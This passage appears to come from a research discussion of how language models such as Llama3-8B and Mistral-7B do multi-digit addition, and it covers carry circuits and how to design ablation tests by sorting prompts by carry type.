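The algorithms and effect sizes in these models may not apply to a large language model. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that they do, and cite an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku combines remembered sums with estimates of size. The heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B do not resemble a carry circuit. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models never had a number format with a separate position for each carry. Small models with the same accuracy can differ in which heads they use and how many heads share a function, so there is little reason to expect a particular score to recur in a model a thousand times larger.

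Predicting specific failures works in pretrained models. The carry heads in Mistral-7B are the best example, but that test relied on Mistral generating one digit at a time. Llama3-8B represents each number as a single token, so it has no separate position for each digit's carry, and a researcher must look for a carry's effect on the whole number.

Sorting prompts by carry can show whether a component is important for one kind of sum or only weakly involved in all of them. Among sums of two numbers below 1,000 whose answer is also below 1,000, about 4% require a carry from the units to pass through the tens into the hundreds. A random sample of 100 prompts therefore contains about four such sums, and removing a component needed only for them could lower average accuracy by just 4 points. Testing 100 of these sums and 100 similar sums without the carry would distinguish the two possibilities.

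The right units are harder to choose in Llama3-8B than in a small transformer trained only on arithmetic. Nguyen knew to reorder the numbers because the task was multiplication modulo a prime, and Nanda and colleagues could remove frequencies one by one because their model only did modular addition. Llama3-8B uses the same neurons and residual stream for text, code and several kinds of arithmetic, so removing a direction that carries digits may also damage other abilities. If its neurons all have small scores, the computation may be spread over many weak parts, or it may lie in a few strong directions that each span many neurons.
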